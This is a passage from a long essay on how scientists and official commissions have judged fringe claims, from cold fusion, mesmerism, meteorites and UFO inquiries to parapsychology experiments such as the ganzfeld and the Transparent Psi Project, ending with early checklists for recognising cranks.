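Some researchers never stopped working on cold fusion. The sociologist Bart Simon studied them in *Undead Science* (2002), whose title refers to research that continues after most scientists consider the dispute closed. A group at the US Naval Research Laboratory spent about eight years on the subject. *Low energy nuclear reaction research at the naval research laboratory* (2013) reports that the group's cells gave off far more energy than chemistry could explain, but in fewer than 6 per cent of runs, which was too few for the group to find the cause.

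An effect that rare would be easy to miss. If heat appeared in 6 per cent of runs, a laboratory that ran 11 cells, as Harwell did, would see none about half the time (0.94¹¹ ≈ 0.51). Six of the 13 groups with negative results in the 1989 table reported how many cells they ran, about 50 in total. If the runs were comparable, the chance that all 50 would show no heat is about 5 per cent at that rate, and more than a third at a rate of 2 per cent. The 1989 experiments were therefore good evidence against a dependable source of energy, but much weaker evidence against a rare anomaly. However, an occasional equipment fault could also produce heat in a few per cent of runs.

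The Breakthrough Institute's *Fusion Runs Hot and Cold* argues that academics have misjudged and ridiculed cold fusion research for over three decades. Stigma can also sustain itself. If able experimenters stay away to protect their reputations, the remaining work may be poor, which then seems to justify the stigma. The 2004 reviewers complained of badly designed and badly documented experiments. But stigma can't explain why famous laboratories failed to confirm the effect in 1989, when they were competing to do so, or why Google's well-funded team failed when it had good reason to want a positive result.

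By November 1989, most laboratories could fairly stop testing cold fusion. The simplest version of the claim had failed repeatedly, and the missing neutrons counted against fusion even in the cells that seemed to produce heat. Several reviewers in 2004 said that more experiments of the same kind would probably teach little. Refusing all further evidence would have been unfair, and the Department of Energy did not do so. A closed cell that worked in an independent laboratory, with helium or tritium increasing in proportion to the heat, would be a good reason to start again.

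Recent claims still fall short of that. In September 2026 the Indian company Hylenr (2026) announced that a reactor it had tested with Texas A&M University ran hotter than a comparison device and contained extra helium. The reactor also contained extra argon, which deuterium fusion does not make, and the neutron count did not differ from the background. The company next plans to test several reactors and measure their heat precisely.

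## Official commissions from mesmerism to UFOs

The two official reviews of cold fusion mostly judged other people's experiments. In 1784 a royal commission in Paris ran its own experiments on Franz Mesmer's animal magnetism, blindfolding patients to test it. Governments have since appointed commissions on other strange claims, including flying saucers, with less clear results. A government can determine much of the outcome before the work starts by choosing the question, the members and the evidence those members may see.

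### Mesmer asks for a trial

Mesmer moved to Paris in 1778. He taught that an invisible fluid fills the universe and that all disease comes from disturbances in its flow through the body. A healer could supposedly direct the fluid with a finger or an iron rod, send it through a wall, reflect it from a mirror or store it in a tree. The theory was easy to test because these claims were unusually specific.

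In September 1780 Mesmer proposed a trial to the Paris Faculty of Medicine. *Royal Commission on Animal Magnetism* (Donaldson, 2014) translates the proposal and the later reports. Twenty-four patients would draw lots, with twelve receiving the Faculty's usual treatments and twelve receiving Mesmer's. Both sides would agree in advance when to examine the patients, and government witnesses from outside medicine would sign the records. Mesmer would keep his method secret. The Faculty refused, and threatened to expel Charles Deslon, the member who had presented the proposal, unless he renounced animal magnetism within a year.

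By 1784 the treatment was so popular that Louis XVI ordered an inquiry. He named four doctors from the same Faculty and, at their request, added five members of the Academy of Sciences, including Benjamin Franklin, the chemist Antoine Lavoisier and the astronomer Jean-Sylvain Bailly. The doctors were hardly neutral, since, as Lavoisier noted, the medical schools would have to close if anyone could cure any disease with a finger. Deslon, who now had a large practice of his own, agreed to teach the commissioners his methods and supply patients.

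At his public sessions, patients sat around an oak tub and pressed iron rods from its lid against the parts that hurt, while someone played the piano. Some patients felt nothing, but others had convulsions, known as crises, and the commissioners saw some that lasted more than three hours.

Deslon wanted the commissioners to judge the fluid by its cures. They declined because many sick people recover without treatment, and they thought it might take centuries of experience to distinguish these recoveries from cures by the fluid. Mesmer's trial would have addressed this problem much sooner, since unaided recoveries should be about equally common in two groups chosen by lot. But with only 24 patients, who had all sorts of diseases, it could have detected only a large difference. If Mesmer's patients had done better, the reason might have been that the Faculty's remedies were harmful. The trial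 also couldn't have shown whether patients improved because of the fluid or because they believed in it.

### Blindfolds, a tree and some cups

Lavoisier planned experiments to separate any effect of the supposed magnetic fluid from the effect of believing in it. The commissioners would magnetise some people without their knowledge and persuade others that they were being magnetised when they were not.

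The commissioners first tested the treatment on themselves. They sat around a private tub once a week, for up to two and a half hours, and felt nothing that they could attribute to the fluid. They then tried 14 sick people, five of whom seemed to feel something. One of the five, François Grenet, felt pain when Deslon held a thumb near his healthier eye and nothing when Deslon held it near the diseased one. The fluid was supposed to reveal where a disease lay.

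A physician named Jumelin, who had worked out his own version of the treatment, then let the commissioners test his subjects. One woman felt heat wherever he pointed as long as she could see him. When she was blindfolded, she felt it in her head while he pointed at her stomach and back, and she had the same sensations when he did nothing. Jumelin also got the same effects while ignoring the magnetic poles that Mesmer and Deslon considered essential.

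None of these people had convulsions, so the commissioners turned to Deslon's most sensitive patients. Deslon brought a boy of about twelve to Franklin's house at Passy and magnetised an apricot tree in the garden while the boy waited indoors. The commissioners blindfolded the boy and had him hug four other trees for two minutes each. At the first, 27 feet from the apricot tree, he sweated and coughed. He felt dazed at the second. At the third he felt worse and said he thought he was getting close to the magnetised tree. At the fourth, 48 feet away from it, he lost consciousness and his limbs went stiff.

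Deslon suggested that all trees are naturally magnetic. The commissioners answered that, if so, a sensitive person could never walk safely in a garden. The test showed that expecting the fluid was enough to produce a crisis, but because the boy collapsed before reaching the apricot tree, it didn't show how that tree would have affected him.

The commissioners used cups of water to test a woman whom the report calls P. In an earlier test, she had gone into convulsions when a commissioner pretended to be Deslon. At Lavoisier's house she was in crisis in the waiting room before anyone had done anything. Once she calmed down, the commissioners handed her several porcelain cups that nobody had magnetised. The second affected her, and the fourth brought on a full crisis. Deslon then gave her water in the cup he had magnetised, and she drank it calmly and said she felt better. Later someone held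 the same cup behind her head for twelve minutes while a doctor examined her eyes, and she didn't react. Her reaction to the unmagnetised cups is weak evidence, since her earlier crisis might have returned. Her lack of reaction to the cup behind her head is better evidence, because the fluid should have worked whether or not she knew the cup was there.

The most careful experiment used a linen worker, Miss B, who had fallen into a crisis at Passy within three minutes of being told that Deslon was behind a closed door. The commissioners invited her to an apartment on the pretext of giving her some sewing. The only free chair stood in a doorway, where they had replaced the door with a double sheet of paper. One of the doctors magnetised her through the paper for half an hour, from a foot and a half away, while she chatted cheerfully and said she was well. He then came into the room and repeated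 the gestures in front of her, but with the poles arranged so that the gestures should have had no effect by Deslon's rules. She felt ill after three minutes and was soon in violent convulsions. The convulsions stopped when he told her it was time to finish and crossed two fingers.

This experiment could have supported Deslon. If Miss B had gone into convulsions behind the paper, the commissioners would have struggled to explain it. A modern experimenter would want more than one subject and would vary the order of the two conditions, but the result agreed with everything else the commissioners had seen.

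### The effect they named and left alone

The commissioners reported in August 1784 that nothing proved the fluid existed. They attributed the crises to touch, imitation and, above all, imagination. They did not accuse the patients of pretending, and they accepted that a patient's hopes can help to cure an illness.

Deslon had told the commissioners in June that imagination probably caused most of the effects, and invited them to study its uses with him. Four years earlier he had asked why doctors should not practise "the medicine of the imagination" if it turned out to be the best. It was a good question, and the commissioners had just developed the methods to answer it. They declined his invitation, partly because the king had asked about the fluid. They also thought convulsions were dangerous and contagious, and cited a church in Paris where, in 1780, 50 or 60 girls had fallen into fits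 within half an hour of the first. In a secret report for the king, they added that male magnetisers could easily take advantage of female patients.

Donaldson defends the commissioners against the charge that they had no interest in the cause, citing a speech in which Bailly told the Academy of Sciences that the results were "facts for a science now new", that of the mind's influence on the body. But Bailly ended the speech by saying that this influence is always dangerous and worth knowing about only to prevent it. The report gave doctors a reason to avoid the subject, and the French medical academy's refusal of about 1840 repeated the mistake of discarding the effect along with the theory.

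Mesmer objected that the commissioners had tested Deslon's magnetism and not his own. The commissioners had expected this and replied that Deslon had been his pupil for years, that the two had treated patients together by the same procedures, and that Deslon's principles matched the 27 propositions Mesmer had published in 1779. Mesmer had also refused to let anyone examine his methods. The reply is sound for the general theory. It would be weaker if Mesmer had claimed a rare personal gift, but he taught that magnetism was a technique anyone could learn.

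### A stone from Lucé

Twelve years before the magnetism report, Lavoisier signed a report that turned out to be wrong. In September 1768, people at Lucé, in north-western France, heard thunderclaps and hissing and found a stone half buried in the soil. Meteorite Times' *An September 1768 Witnessed Fall* recounts that the stone was supposedly too hot to pick up, and that a priest named Bacheley sent a piece to the Academy of Sciences.

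The Academy gave the stone to Lavoisier and his colleagues Fougeroux and Cadet. They analysed it chemically and reported in 1772 that it was sandstone rich in pyrite, a common iron mineral, and had not fallen from the sky. According to Espace pour la vie (2023), the Montreal museum group, the three men mistook grains of metal for pyrite and concluded that lightning had struck an ordinary stone.

According to the sociologist Westrum's *Science and Social Intelligence about Anomalies*, the Academy was the first scientific academy to analyse a supposedly fallen stone and publish the result. Westrum traces the Academy's reputation for hostility to meteorites to that report, and says that when its member Patrin later argued against them, he did so as an individual. In the popular version of the story, by contrast, the Academy refused to investigate. Tes' *Meteorite mess*, for example, has Lavoisier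 announcing that stones cannot fall from the sky because there are no stones in the sky, and the Academy declaring witnesses mentally deranged.

The chemists started out sceptical, writing that "true physicists" had always doubted such stones. Marvin (2006), in *Meteorites in History*, explains that scholars had accepted Newton's view that space must be empty. They had also inherited old reports of rains of blood, milk and wool, and falling stones seemed to belong with these.

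The report's main weakness was that its test couldn't have detected a fallen stone. Nobody knew what such stones were made of, so no chemical result would have counted as evidence of a fall. But the Academy had also received two other stones from different places in 1769, and its own historian remarked on how alike the three were. There was no reason to expect ordinary stones from scattered sites to match, so comparing all three properly would have been a better test than analysing one.

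### Three thousand stones at L'Aigle

Before the next French inquiry, the German physicist Ernst Chladni published a 63-page book in 1794 arguing that stones and lumps of iron enter the atmosphere from space and become fireballs (Marvin, 2007, *Ernst Florens Friedrich Chladni (1756–1827) and the origins of modern meteorite research*). Stones fell at Siena the same year, in Yorkshire in 1795 and near Benares in 1798. The chemist Edward Howard and the mineralogist Jacques-Louis de Bournon then compared several of them. They found that the stones resembled one another and that the irons contained nickel, an unusual combination.

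The Siena fall also prompted an Italian scholar named Tata to publish an account of an older one. He had received a stone and a sworn account of its fall about 39 years earlier but had not dared to publish them. In *The Effect of Ridicule*, Westrum describes how Tata himself had struggled not to laugh when he first heard the story. Mockery discouraged people from reporting falls, so falls seemed rarer than they were, which made the remaining reports easier to mock.

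On 26 April 1803 about 3,000 stones fell around L'Aigle, a market town in Normandy. The interior minister sent Jean-Baptiste Biot, a young physicist who already favoured the meteorite explanation, to investigate. Biot began questioning travellers before he reached the town. According to *Jean Baptiste Biot founder of the scientific study of meteorites* (Cambridge University Press, 2021), he checked the local minerals and manufactured objects before taking statements from coachmen, clergymen and others. He found that the fallen stones differed from the local rock. The American Astronomical Society (2018) adds that he considered how biased each witness might be. He also mapped where the stones had landed.

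Biot's method limited the harm his sympathies could do. If similar stones had turned up in a local quarry or among the waste from a forge, the case for a fall would have failed. People who had never met described the same explosions, and the map connected their accounts to stones that anyone could collect. A month after the report, one writer quoted in Amusing Planet's *The L'Aigle Meteorite Shower And The Birth of Meteoritics* (2024) said that opinion had moved from doubt to certainty.

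Biot had far better evidence than the chemists of 1772. He had thousands of fresh stones, Howard's analyses to compare them with, and a town full of witnesses, while they had one stone and a story relayed by a priest. Such limited evidence was usual, as Westrum explains in *A Missed Connection*. A fireball may be visible across several thousand square miles, so scholars often saw one themselves, but only the few people nearby see a stone land. The Academy's mistake in 1772 was to report that no stone had fallen, when it could reasonably have reported that the fall was unproven.

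### The Condon study

Reports of unidentified flying objects (UFOs), like reports of stones falling from the sky, depend on scattered witnesses, but they usually come with no object to examine. The United States Air Force collected 12,618 UFO reports between 1947 and 1969 and left 701 unexplained. In 1966, under pressure from Congress and the press, it paid the University of Colorado for an independent study. The physicist Edward Condon, a former director of the National Bureau of Standards, led the study, which eventually cost more than $500,000.

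Before the university accepted the contract, Robert Low, later the project's coordinator, wrote a memo to two administrators. He suggested that the study could appear objective to the public while other scientists saw a group with "an almost zero expectation of finding a saucer". Staff members found the memo in 1967, and it reached James McDonald, an atmospheric physicist who thought UFOs deserved serious study. Condon dismissed two of the staff in February 1968, and *Look* magazine printed the story that spring. By then Condon had said publicly that he thought there was nothing in the subject.

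Condon's report appeared in January 1969, with 59 numbered case studies. He wrote in the opening summary that 21 years of UFO reports had added nothing to scientific knowledge and that further extensive study probably could not be justified. A panel of eleven members of the National Academy of Sciences read the report and endorsed its methods and conclusions, but did not reinvestigate the cases. The Air Force closed its own UFO project that December.

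By a common count, Condon's staff failed to explain about 30 per cent of the cases. A committee of the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics argued in 1970 that so many unexplained cases were a reason to keep studying UFOs. Critics also complained that Condon's summary ignored his own investigators. One investigator, William Hartmann, had examined two photographs that a farmer took near McMinnville, Oregon, in 1950. He found them consistent with a large, artificial, metallic disc, though he couldn't exclude a hoax.

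Low's memorandum is evidence that the organisers expected to find nothing, and people with that expectation may stop looking too soon. But it doesn't show that any particular case was wrongly explained. The critics' figure of 30 per cent unexplained is also hard to interpret. Some sightings of ordinary things will remain unexplained because witnesses misjudge distances and nobody took measurements, and the study's investigators had no way of knowing how many such cases to expect.

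On 3 March 1968, debris from a Soviet spacecraft, Zond 4, burned up over the eastern United States. Most witnesses described a line of bright fragments, but some reported a cigar-shaped craft with lighted windows. Because the investigators knew what the object was, they could see how far honest people's reports had strayed from the facts. If the only surviving report had come from someone who described windows, the sighting might well have stayed unexplained.

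### NASA, the Pentagon and the missing data

In 2022 NASA appointed a panel of 16 people, chaired by the astrophysicist David Spergel, with a budget of no more than $100,000. NASA asked them to advise on what data would be needed to study "unidentified anomalous phenomena", the government's current term for UFOs, not to solve old cases. They used only unclassified material. In September 2023 they reported that they had found no evidence of an extraterrestrial origin, and that most of the data were too poor to support any conclusion.

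The panel's best example was a US Navy video in which an object seems to race across the sea. The display showed the aircraft's height and speed, the camera's angle and the distance to the object. The panel used these numbers to calculate that the object was about 13,000 feet up and moving at around 40 miles an hour, which is a normal wind speed at that height. Most of the apparent motion came from the movement of the aircraft carrying the camera.

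The Pentagon's All-domain Anomaly Resolution Office, founded in 2022, also has access to classified data. Its historical review, published in March 2024, found no evidence that any American programme had ever held alien technology, and attributed such stories largely to people repeating one another. Critics replied that the Defense Department was investigating itself. They gained some support in June 2025, when the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the review had left out evidence of military officers spreading false UFO stories, in some cases to hide secret weapons.

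In its annual report of November 2024, the office counted 757 new reports, for a total of 1,652 by that October. It had explained, or was ready to explain, 292 of the new ones as balloons, birds, drones and other ordinary objects. It set aside 444 for lack of data and thought 21 deserved further analysis. The unexplained share is therefore 3 per cent, or 61 per cent if the reports with too little data are included, and neither figure is much evidence of what was in the sky.

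Better data would help more than further testimony. At a hearing in September 2025, a congressman showed a military video, reportedly recorded off Yemen in October 2024, in which a missile appears to hit a bright object without stopping it. Without the accompanying sensor readings, people outside the government could not analyze this video the way NASA's panel had analyzed the Navy's.

### What makes a commission informative

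| Inquiry | Blind tests | Could the result have gone either way? | Access to the best cases | Published data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal magnetism, 1784 | Yes | Yes | Deslon's most sensitive patients, but not Mesmer | Yes, test by test |
| Lucé stone, 1772 | No | Hardly | One stone of three | Yes |
| L'Aigle, 1803 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, with a map |
| Condon study, 1966–68 | No | Doubtful | Some, often years late | Yes, case by case |
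| NASA panel, 2022–23 | No | It was asked about data, not causes | Unclassified only | Yes |
| Pentagon office, from 2022 | No | In principle | Yes, including secret data | Mostly summaries |

Investigators' opinions matter less when their tests could prove them wrong. Biot believed in meteorites and the 1784 commissioners doubted the mesmeric fluid, but both used such tests. Condon's doubts did more damage because his conclusion rested on his overall judgement of a mixed set of cases, and readers had no simple result to check it against.

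A commission can partly make up for this by publishing its evidence. Condon printed the cases that his critics later used against his summary, so they could argue about the McMinnville case without having to trust him. Outsiders have to trust the Pentagon's office more, since they can't examine most of the cases it has closed.

A commission can test its own investigators blind, even though it can't stage a meteorite fall or a UFO sighting. The Pentagon's office could mix recordings of known balloons, aircraft and satellites into its caseload, remove some of the data to match the gaps in real reports, and count how many its analysts failed to identify. If they failed about as often as they do with real sightings, the unexplained cases would need no special explanation. A much lower failure rate would be a reason to examine the 21 cases more closely.

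## Parapsychology after a century of testing

Parapsychology, the study of telepathy and other supposed psychic powers, is the best example of a fringe claim that scientists have investigated for generations. Its researchers have long used blind tests like those of the 1784 commission on mesmerism. Parapsychologists call the supposed effects psi, and most of their experiments look for extrasensory perception (ESP), or knowledge gained without the senses.

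British scholars founded the Society for Psychical Research in London in 1882. In 1886 three members published *Phantasms of the Living*, a large collection of reports from people who had seen or sensed someone around the time that person died. Such stories can't show how often people have similar visions when nobody dies. The society later asked 17,000 people about hallucinations, but it still had to rely on their memories.

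### Rhine's cards and his critics

In the 1930s, Joseph Banks Rhine, a researcher at Duke University, made extrasensory perception easier to test. He used packs of 25 cards, with five cards for each of five symbols, so someone guessing at random should get about five right. In one famous series, Hubert Pearce guessed cards that Rhine's assistant was handling in another building. He got 558 right out of 1,850, when chance would give about 370. Luck could not plausibly explain this, so critics looked for mistakes and cheating.

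John Palmer describes the critics' objections to Rhine's card-guessing tests in the Journal of Parapsychology (2018), which Rhine helped to found in 1937. Some critics said that guessers could pick up visual cues from the cards. Others suspected errors in recording the guesses, or pointed out that an experimenter could inflate a score by stopping while the guesser was ahead. Rhine's group tightened its methods, and a review of the journal's first five years found more emphasis on safeguards and fewer outstanding scores. The decline is what one would expect if the early scores had come partly from these flaws, though it doesn't prove that they did.

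In 1961 the psychologist C. E. M. Hansel argued that Pearce could have slipped out of his room to look at the cards. He showed that cheating was possible, but not that it had happened. In 1974, however, members of Rhine's institute caught a colleague, Walter Levy, faking data in an experiment on rodents, and Levy resigned.

Rhine was less willing to change his policy of leaving most failed experiments unpublished. If 100 laboratories test an effect that doesn't exist, about five will get a result that passes the usual 5 per cent test of significance. A journal that prints only those five makes the effect look real. Other parapsychologists made this argument against Rhine in 1976, and their professional association came to discourage selective reporting.

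### Ping-pong balls and four pictures

In the 1970s Charles Honorton and others developed the ganzfeld experiment, named after a German word for "whole field". A participant relaxes under a red light with half a ping-pong ball over each eye, while headphones play a steady hiss. In the usual version, a "sender" in another room looks at a randomly chosen picture or video clip. For 15 to 30 minutes the participant describes aloud whatever comes to mind, then tries to pick out the sender's picture or clip from a set of four. Guessing would succeed 25 per cent of the time.

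Honorton pooled 28 studies in 1985 and found a hit rate of 38 per cent. The psychologist Ray Hyman, a leading critic, found many flaws in the studies. Some experimenters had randomized the pictures poorly, for example, and some had tried several ways of scoring. If the participant judged the same print the sender had handled, marks on it might also give the answer away.

Hyman and Honorton then stopped exchanging critiques and wrote *A joint communiqué* (1986), in which they agreed that selective reporting and multiple analyses could not reasonably explain the overall result. They still disagreed about whether it was evidence for psi, and said that the final verdict should depend on new experiments by a wider range of investigators. They specified that investigators should use a duplicate set of pictures for judging, document the randomisation and choose statistical tests in advance.

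Honorton ran new experiments in which a computer chose the pictures and video clips, and the hit rate was 32.2 per cent. Hyman accepted that this was above chance but still had doubts about the randomisation. He also noted that the above-chance results came from the video clips, and that the hit rate for still pictures was about chance, unlike in the earlier studies.

### Utts and Hyman on the government's experiments

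For about two decades, the US government funded research on remote viewing, in which a person tries to describe a distant place or hidden picture. In 1995 the statistician Jessica Utts and Hyman each reviewed the results and disagreed about them.

Utts concluded that ESP, which she called anomalous cognition, "is possible and has been demonstrated". She argued that several laboratories had found effects of similar size and that nobody had identified flaws that could explain them all. Hyman agreed that the results were too strong to be statistical flukes, but did not accept that they demonstrated ESP. He objected that the programme's director had judged how well the descriptions matched the targets. He also objected that parapsychologists define psi only as whatever remains after they have excluded normal explanations, so the effect of an undiscovered flaw would also count as psi.

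Utts and Hyman disagreed about how much an unexplained statistic can prove. Utts's standard is normal in fields where researchers already know that the kind of effect they are measuring exists. Hyman's is better suited to parapsychology, where a hidden error and a new human ability would produce the same excess of hits. But Hyman also had an obligation to tell parapsychologists what evidence would satisfy him, and his joint statement with Honorton had specified repeated success in better experiments by different researchers.

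### What the later pooled results found

Such success was hard to establish. Milton and Wiseman (1999), in *Does Psi Exist?*, pooled 30 ganzfeld studies from seven laboratories that followed the stricter guidelines, and found almost no effect. Utts replied that the sessions added together had 327 hits in 1,198, or 27.3 per cent, which is barely statistically significant. Storm, Tressoldi and Di Risio (2010), in *Meta-Analysis of Free-Response Studies, 1992–2008*, then found a clear effect in 29 studies, most of them newer.

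The largest analysis is by Tressoldi and Storm (2024), in *Stage 2 Registered Report*, and covers 113 results published from 1974 to 2020. These analyses mostly report an effect size instead of a hit rate. For a test with four choices, it is roughly

(hit rate − 0.25) ÷ √(0.25 × 0.75)

The table uses this formula to convert the effect sizes into approximate hit rates.

| Analysis | Studies or results | Effect size | Hit rate (chance is 25%) |
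|---|---|---|---|
| Honorton, 1985 | 28 | – | 38% |
| Honorton's computer-controlled studies | 11 | – | 32.2% |
| Milton and Wiseman | 30 | 0.013 | about 25.6% |
| Storm and colleagues | 29 | 0.142 | about 31% |
| Tressoldi and Storm | 113 | about 0.08 | about 28.5% |

Tressoldi and Storm published their plan and had it reviewed before doing the analysis. This kept them from choosing a favourable method afterwards, but it could not repair flaws in experiments that other people had run up to 46 years earlier. The median effect was only 0.017, so a typical study found almost nothing, and a minority with high scores produced most of the average effect. Those studies may have used gifted participants, since people selected for promising traits did about three times as well as others. The studies may also have had more errors.

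The studies were also small, averaging 43 sessions. An experimenter would need nearly 1,000 sessions to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.08.

### Bem's nine experiments

In 2011 Daryl Bem, a well-known social psychologist at Cornell University, published nine experiments on precognition, or knowledge of the future, in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*, one of the field's leading journals. The experiments had more than 1,000 participants, and eight of the nine gave statistically significant results. The average effect size was 0.22, measured as the difference from chance divided by the standard deviation of the scores.

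In the first experiment, participants saw two curtains on a screen and guessed which one hid a picture. The computer chose the correct side only after they had answered. When the picture was erotic, they were right in 53.07 per cent of 1,560 trials. Chance alone would produce a score at least that high in slightly fewer than one in a hundred experiments.

Many psychologists thought the conclusion was absurd, but they couldn't easily dismiss the methods, which they used themselves. In 2012 two teams reported that they could not reproduce some of Bem's other results. One team had trouble publishing at first because Bem's journal declined to consider a paper that only repeated earlier experiments, a policy that made a false result easier to publish than its correction.

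Another 2011 paper helped explain how careful researchers could get such results. Joseph Simmons, Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn simulated experiments with no real effect. When the researcher could make four common choices after seeing the data, such as adding participants or dropping a condition, the chance of a false positive rose from 5 per cent to about 61 per cent. A review titled *International initiatives to enhance awareness and uptake of open research in psychology* lists Bem's paper among the events that set off the reform of psychology's methods. Fraud by the psychologist Diederik Stapel, exposed around the same time, was another. Journals now publish more replications, and many psychologists preregister their studies by recording the hypothesis and analysis before collecting data.

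### The Transparent Psi Project

In *Raising the value of research studies in psychological science*, Kekecs, Palfi and an international team of colleagues (2023) repeated Bem's first experiment with nearly every safeguard his critics could have wanted. They first asked 29 experts to help design it, of whom 15 believed that Bem's results showed ESP and 14 did not. After two rounds of review, the panel agreed that the method was sound and decided in advance what to conclude from each possible outcome.

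Ten laboratories took part. Each participant made 36 guesses, 18 of them for erotic pictures, the only kind that had produced an effect for Bem. The software sent every guess to a public website during the study, so nobody could quietly discard bad sessions. Experimenters had to submit a video of a practice session before starting, and outside auditors checked the project.

The researchers had planned to stop early if four statistical tests all gave the same clear result, and they stopped at the first opportunity. By then 2,115 people had made 37,836 guesses for erotic pictures, and 49.89 per cent of the guesses were right, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. The researchers estimated that the true rate lay between 49.11 and 50.67 per cent, well below Bem's 53.07.

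The statistician Andrew Gelman had declined to help design the study, writing in *Why I’m not participating in the Transparent Psi Project* (2017) that preregistration can't solve the problem of small effects and poor measurements. This is true of a small study, but Kekecs and colleagues collected enough guesses to have a better than 95 per cent chance of detecting a true hit rate of 51 per cent. They could easily have missed a rate of 50.2 per cent, though an effect that small would not support Bem's original figure.

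A later audit by James Kennedy found that the team had not fully followed its own plan. In a correction to their paper, Kekecs, Palfi and colleagues (2023) acknowledged that the auditors could not check the software continuously, that the server had overwritten its access records and that one auditor had links to a participating laboratory. These lapses are unlikely to have hidden a real effect. The team admitted that some would have mattered more if the result had been positive, because a critic could then have suspected tampering.

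Some parapsychologists believe a sceptical experimenter can suppress psi. Most of the laboratory leaders were sceptics, but the panel knew of this idea when it approved the design. Patrizio Tressoldi, who co-wrote the large ganzfeld analysis, ran one of the laboratories and tested 291 people. He and Storm now recommend the project as a model for ganzfeld research.

### Are the data irrelevant?

During the project, psychologists were arguing about whether such experiments had any point. In 2018 Etzel Cardeña, a psychologist at Lund University, reviewed the evidence for psi in *American Psychologist*, the main journal of the American Psychological Association. Cardeña concluded that it was comparable to the evidence for accepted phenomena in psychology and medicine, according to *James Alcock*, an article in the Society for Psychical Research's Psi Encyclopedia.

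Arthur Reber and James Alcock answered in the same journal the next year, and summarised their case for general readers in *Why Parapsychological Claims Cannot Be True*. They argued that psi would violate basic principles of physics, such as the rule that causes come before their effects. They did not examine Cardeña's data, which they compared to data showing that pigs fly. Since pigs can't fly, they reasoned, such data must be mistaken. Cardeña objected that they had called the data "necessarily flawed" without identifying the flaws, and that physics was not their field. His full reply and several others appeared in the Journal of Scientific Exploration (2019), which specialises in unorthodox claims.

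Their argument resembles the one against perpetual motion machines, but it doesn't apply to every parapsychological claim. The rule that causes come before their effects counts strongly against precognition, but not against telepathy between two people at the same moment. Telepathy has no known mechanism, which is a good reason to doubt it but not proof that it is impossible.

Bayes' rule shows how much the data should matter. It says that

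odds after the evidence = odds before × Bayes factor

The Bayes factor is how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Someone who gives psi a probability of exactly zero will still give it zero after any amount of evidence. This is in effect Reber and Alcock's position, and it would make the null result of the Transparent Psi Project as irrelevant as Bem's positive one.

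Suppose instead that someone gives telepathy a probability of 1 in 100,000. Tressoldi and Storm calculated a Bayes factor of 89.5 for the ganzfeld results, which would raise the probability to about 1 in 1,100. The Bayes factor is not very stable, since it was 1,909 in Tressoldi's 2023 version of the *Stage 2 Registered Report*.

Even this overstates the case for telepathy, because the Bayes factor compares psi only with pure chance, and flawed methods could also produce too many hits. Suppose there was a 1 in 10 chance beforehand that bias affected the whole set of studies, and that bias would explain the results as well as telepathy does. The probability of telepathy then rises only to about 1 in 11,000, while that of bias rises to 91 per cent. Someone who initially gave telepathy a 1 per cent chance would end at about 8 per cent.

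Cardeña may well be right that the evidence for psi is as good as that for many accepted findings in psychology. But those findings were usually much more plausible before they were tested, and the replication failures since 2011 suggest that psychologists had accepted some of them too easily. Reber and Alcock were right to demand unusually strong evidence but wrong to say that no evidence could count. The Transparent Psi Project was able to change minds because its safeguards removed most of the room for bias. Each of its main Bayes factors favoured chance by more than 25 to 1, so even someone who had thought Bem's effect as likely as not should now give it a probability of less than 4 per cent.

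### Better methods without agreement

Parapsychologists adopted some good practices before most psychologists did. In the 1970s the *European Journal of Parapsychology* used an early form of registered report, in which editors assess a study's plan before anyone knows the results. The field's journals also eventually published many failed experiments. Critics contributed to these improvements by repeatedly finding weaknesses that experimenters then had to fix.

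Alcock's *Parapsychology* concludes that the field deserves no more scientific status than it had a century ago, while Tressoldi and Storm think the ganzfeld evidence for psi is sufficient. The public has heard more about the successes than the failures. The Skeptic's *The Transparent Psi Project* (2023) notes that Bem appeared on national television, but the failure of the large replication made no headlines.

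The experiments are useful to other scientists even if psi does not exist, because the number of positive results would then measure how often ordinary research methods produce false positives. The epidemiologist John Ioannidis made this point in 2005 about what he called null fields, in which researchers study effects that don't exist. About 30 of the 113 ganzfeld results were statistically significant, but chance alone should have produced about six. If there is no telepathy, selective reporting, flexible analysis, faulty procedures and perhaps some fraud produced the other 24 or so. A similar share of positive results in another field would therefore be weak evidence that its effects are real.

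This argument assumes that psi does not exist, so it can't show that psi does not exist. Kekecs and colleagues tested one of its predictions, that Bem's effect would disappear once they controlled the known sources of bias, and the effect did disappear. Nobody has yet published a ganzfeld experiment of comparable size and openness. About 1,000 sessions, with a design that both sides approved, would be enough to detect the average effect that Tressoldi and Storm reported.

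## Checklists for recognising cranks, tested on known cases

Most unorthodox claims get less attention than psychologists have given telepathy. People who regularly receive such claims have only minutes to choose which to consider, and since 1950 several scientists and writers have listed warning signs that could help.

### Four lists

The American writer Martin Gardner published the article "The Hermit Scientist" in 1950 and expanded it into a book in 1952. According to Scientific American's *Hermits and Cranks* (2002), he thought the "first and most important" trait of cranks was that they work in almost total isolation from their colleagues. Leiter Reports' *On “Cranks”* (2010) quotes a passage in which he uses isolation to mean having "no fruitful contacts with fellow researchers", rather than being geographically remote.

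The other main trait Gardner gave for cranks was a tendency to paranoia, and *Gardner on Pseudo-scientists* (2010) reprints the five ways he expected it to show. The crank thinks he is a genius, thinks his colleagues are blockheads, believes they persecute him, attacks the greatest scientists and the best-established theories, and often writes in his own jargon. Isolation and paranoia both suggest that an author no longer learns from criticism. Nobody has looked for an isolated author's mistakes, and an author who feels persecuted has a reason to ignore anyone who does.

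Irving Langmuir was more interested in how able and honest scientists fool themselves. *Pathological Science* (Langmuir, 1968), the transcript of a talk he gave in 1953, describes his 1929 visit to the physicists Bergen Davis and Barnes at Columbia University. They claimed that alpha particles captured electrons only at certain exact voltages. Barnes tested this by counting faint flashes on a screen in a dark room while an assistant set the voltage. Langmuir wrote out an order for switching the voltage on and off, and at first Barnes's counts matched it. Langmuir then realised that Barnes could see the assistant sit back in his chair whenever there was nothing to adjust. When the assistant kept adjusting throughout, only about half the readings were right. Langmuir told Barnes that he was measuring nothing, and Barnes immediately blamed the result on gas in the tube.

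From this and similar cases Langmuir drew six signs:

- The effect is about the same size however strong its cause is.
- It stays close to the limit of detection, or shows up only in a large number of measurements.
- The experimenters claim great accuracy.
- They propose fantastic theories contrary to experience.
- They answer criticism with excuses thought up on the spot.
- Their supporters rise to about half of those involved and then dwindle to almost none.

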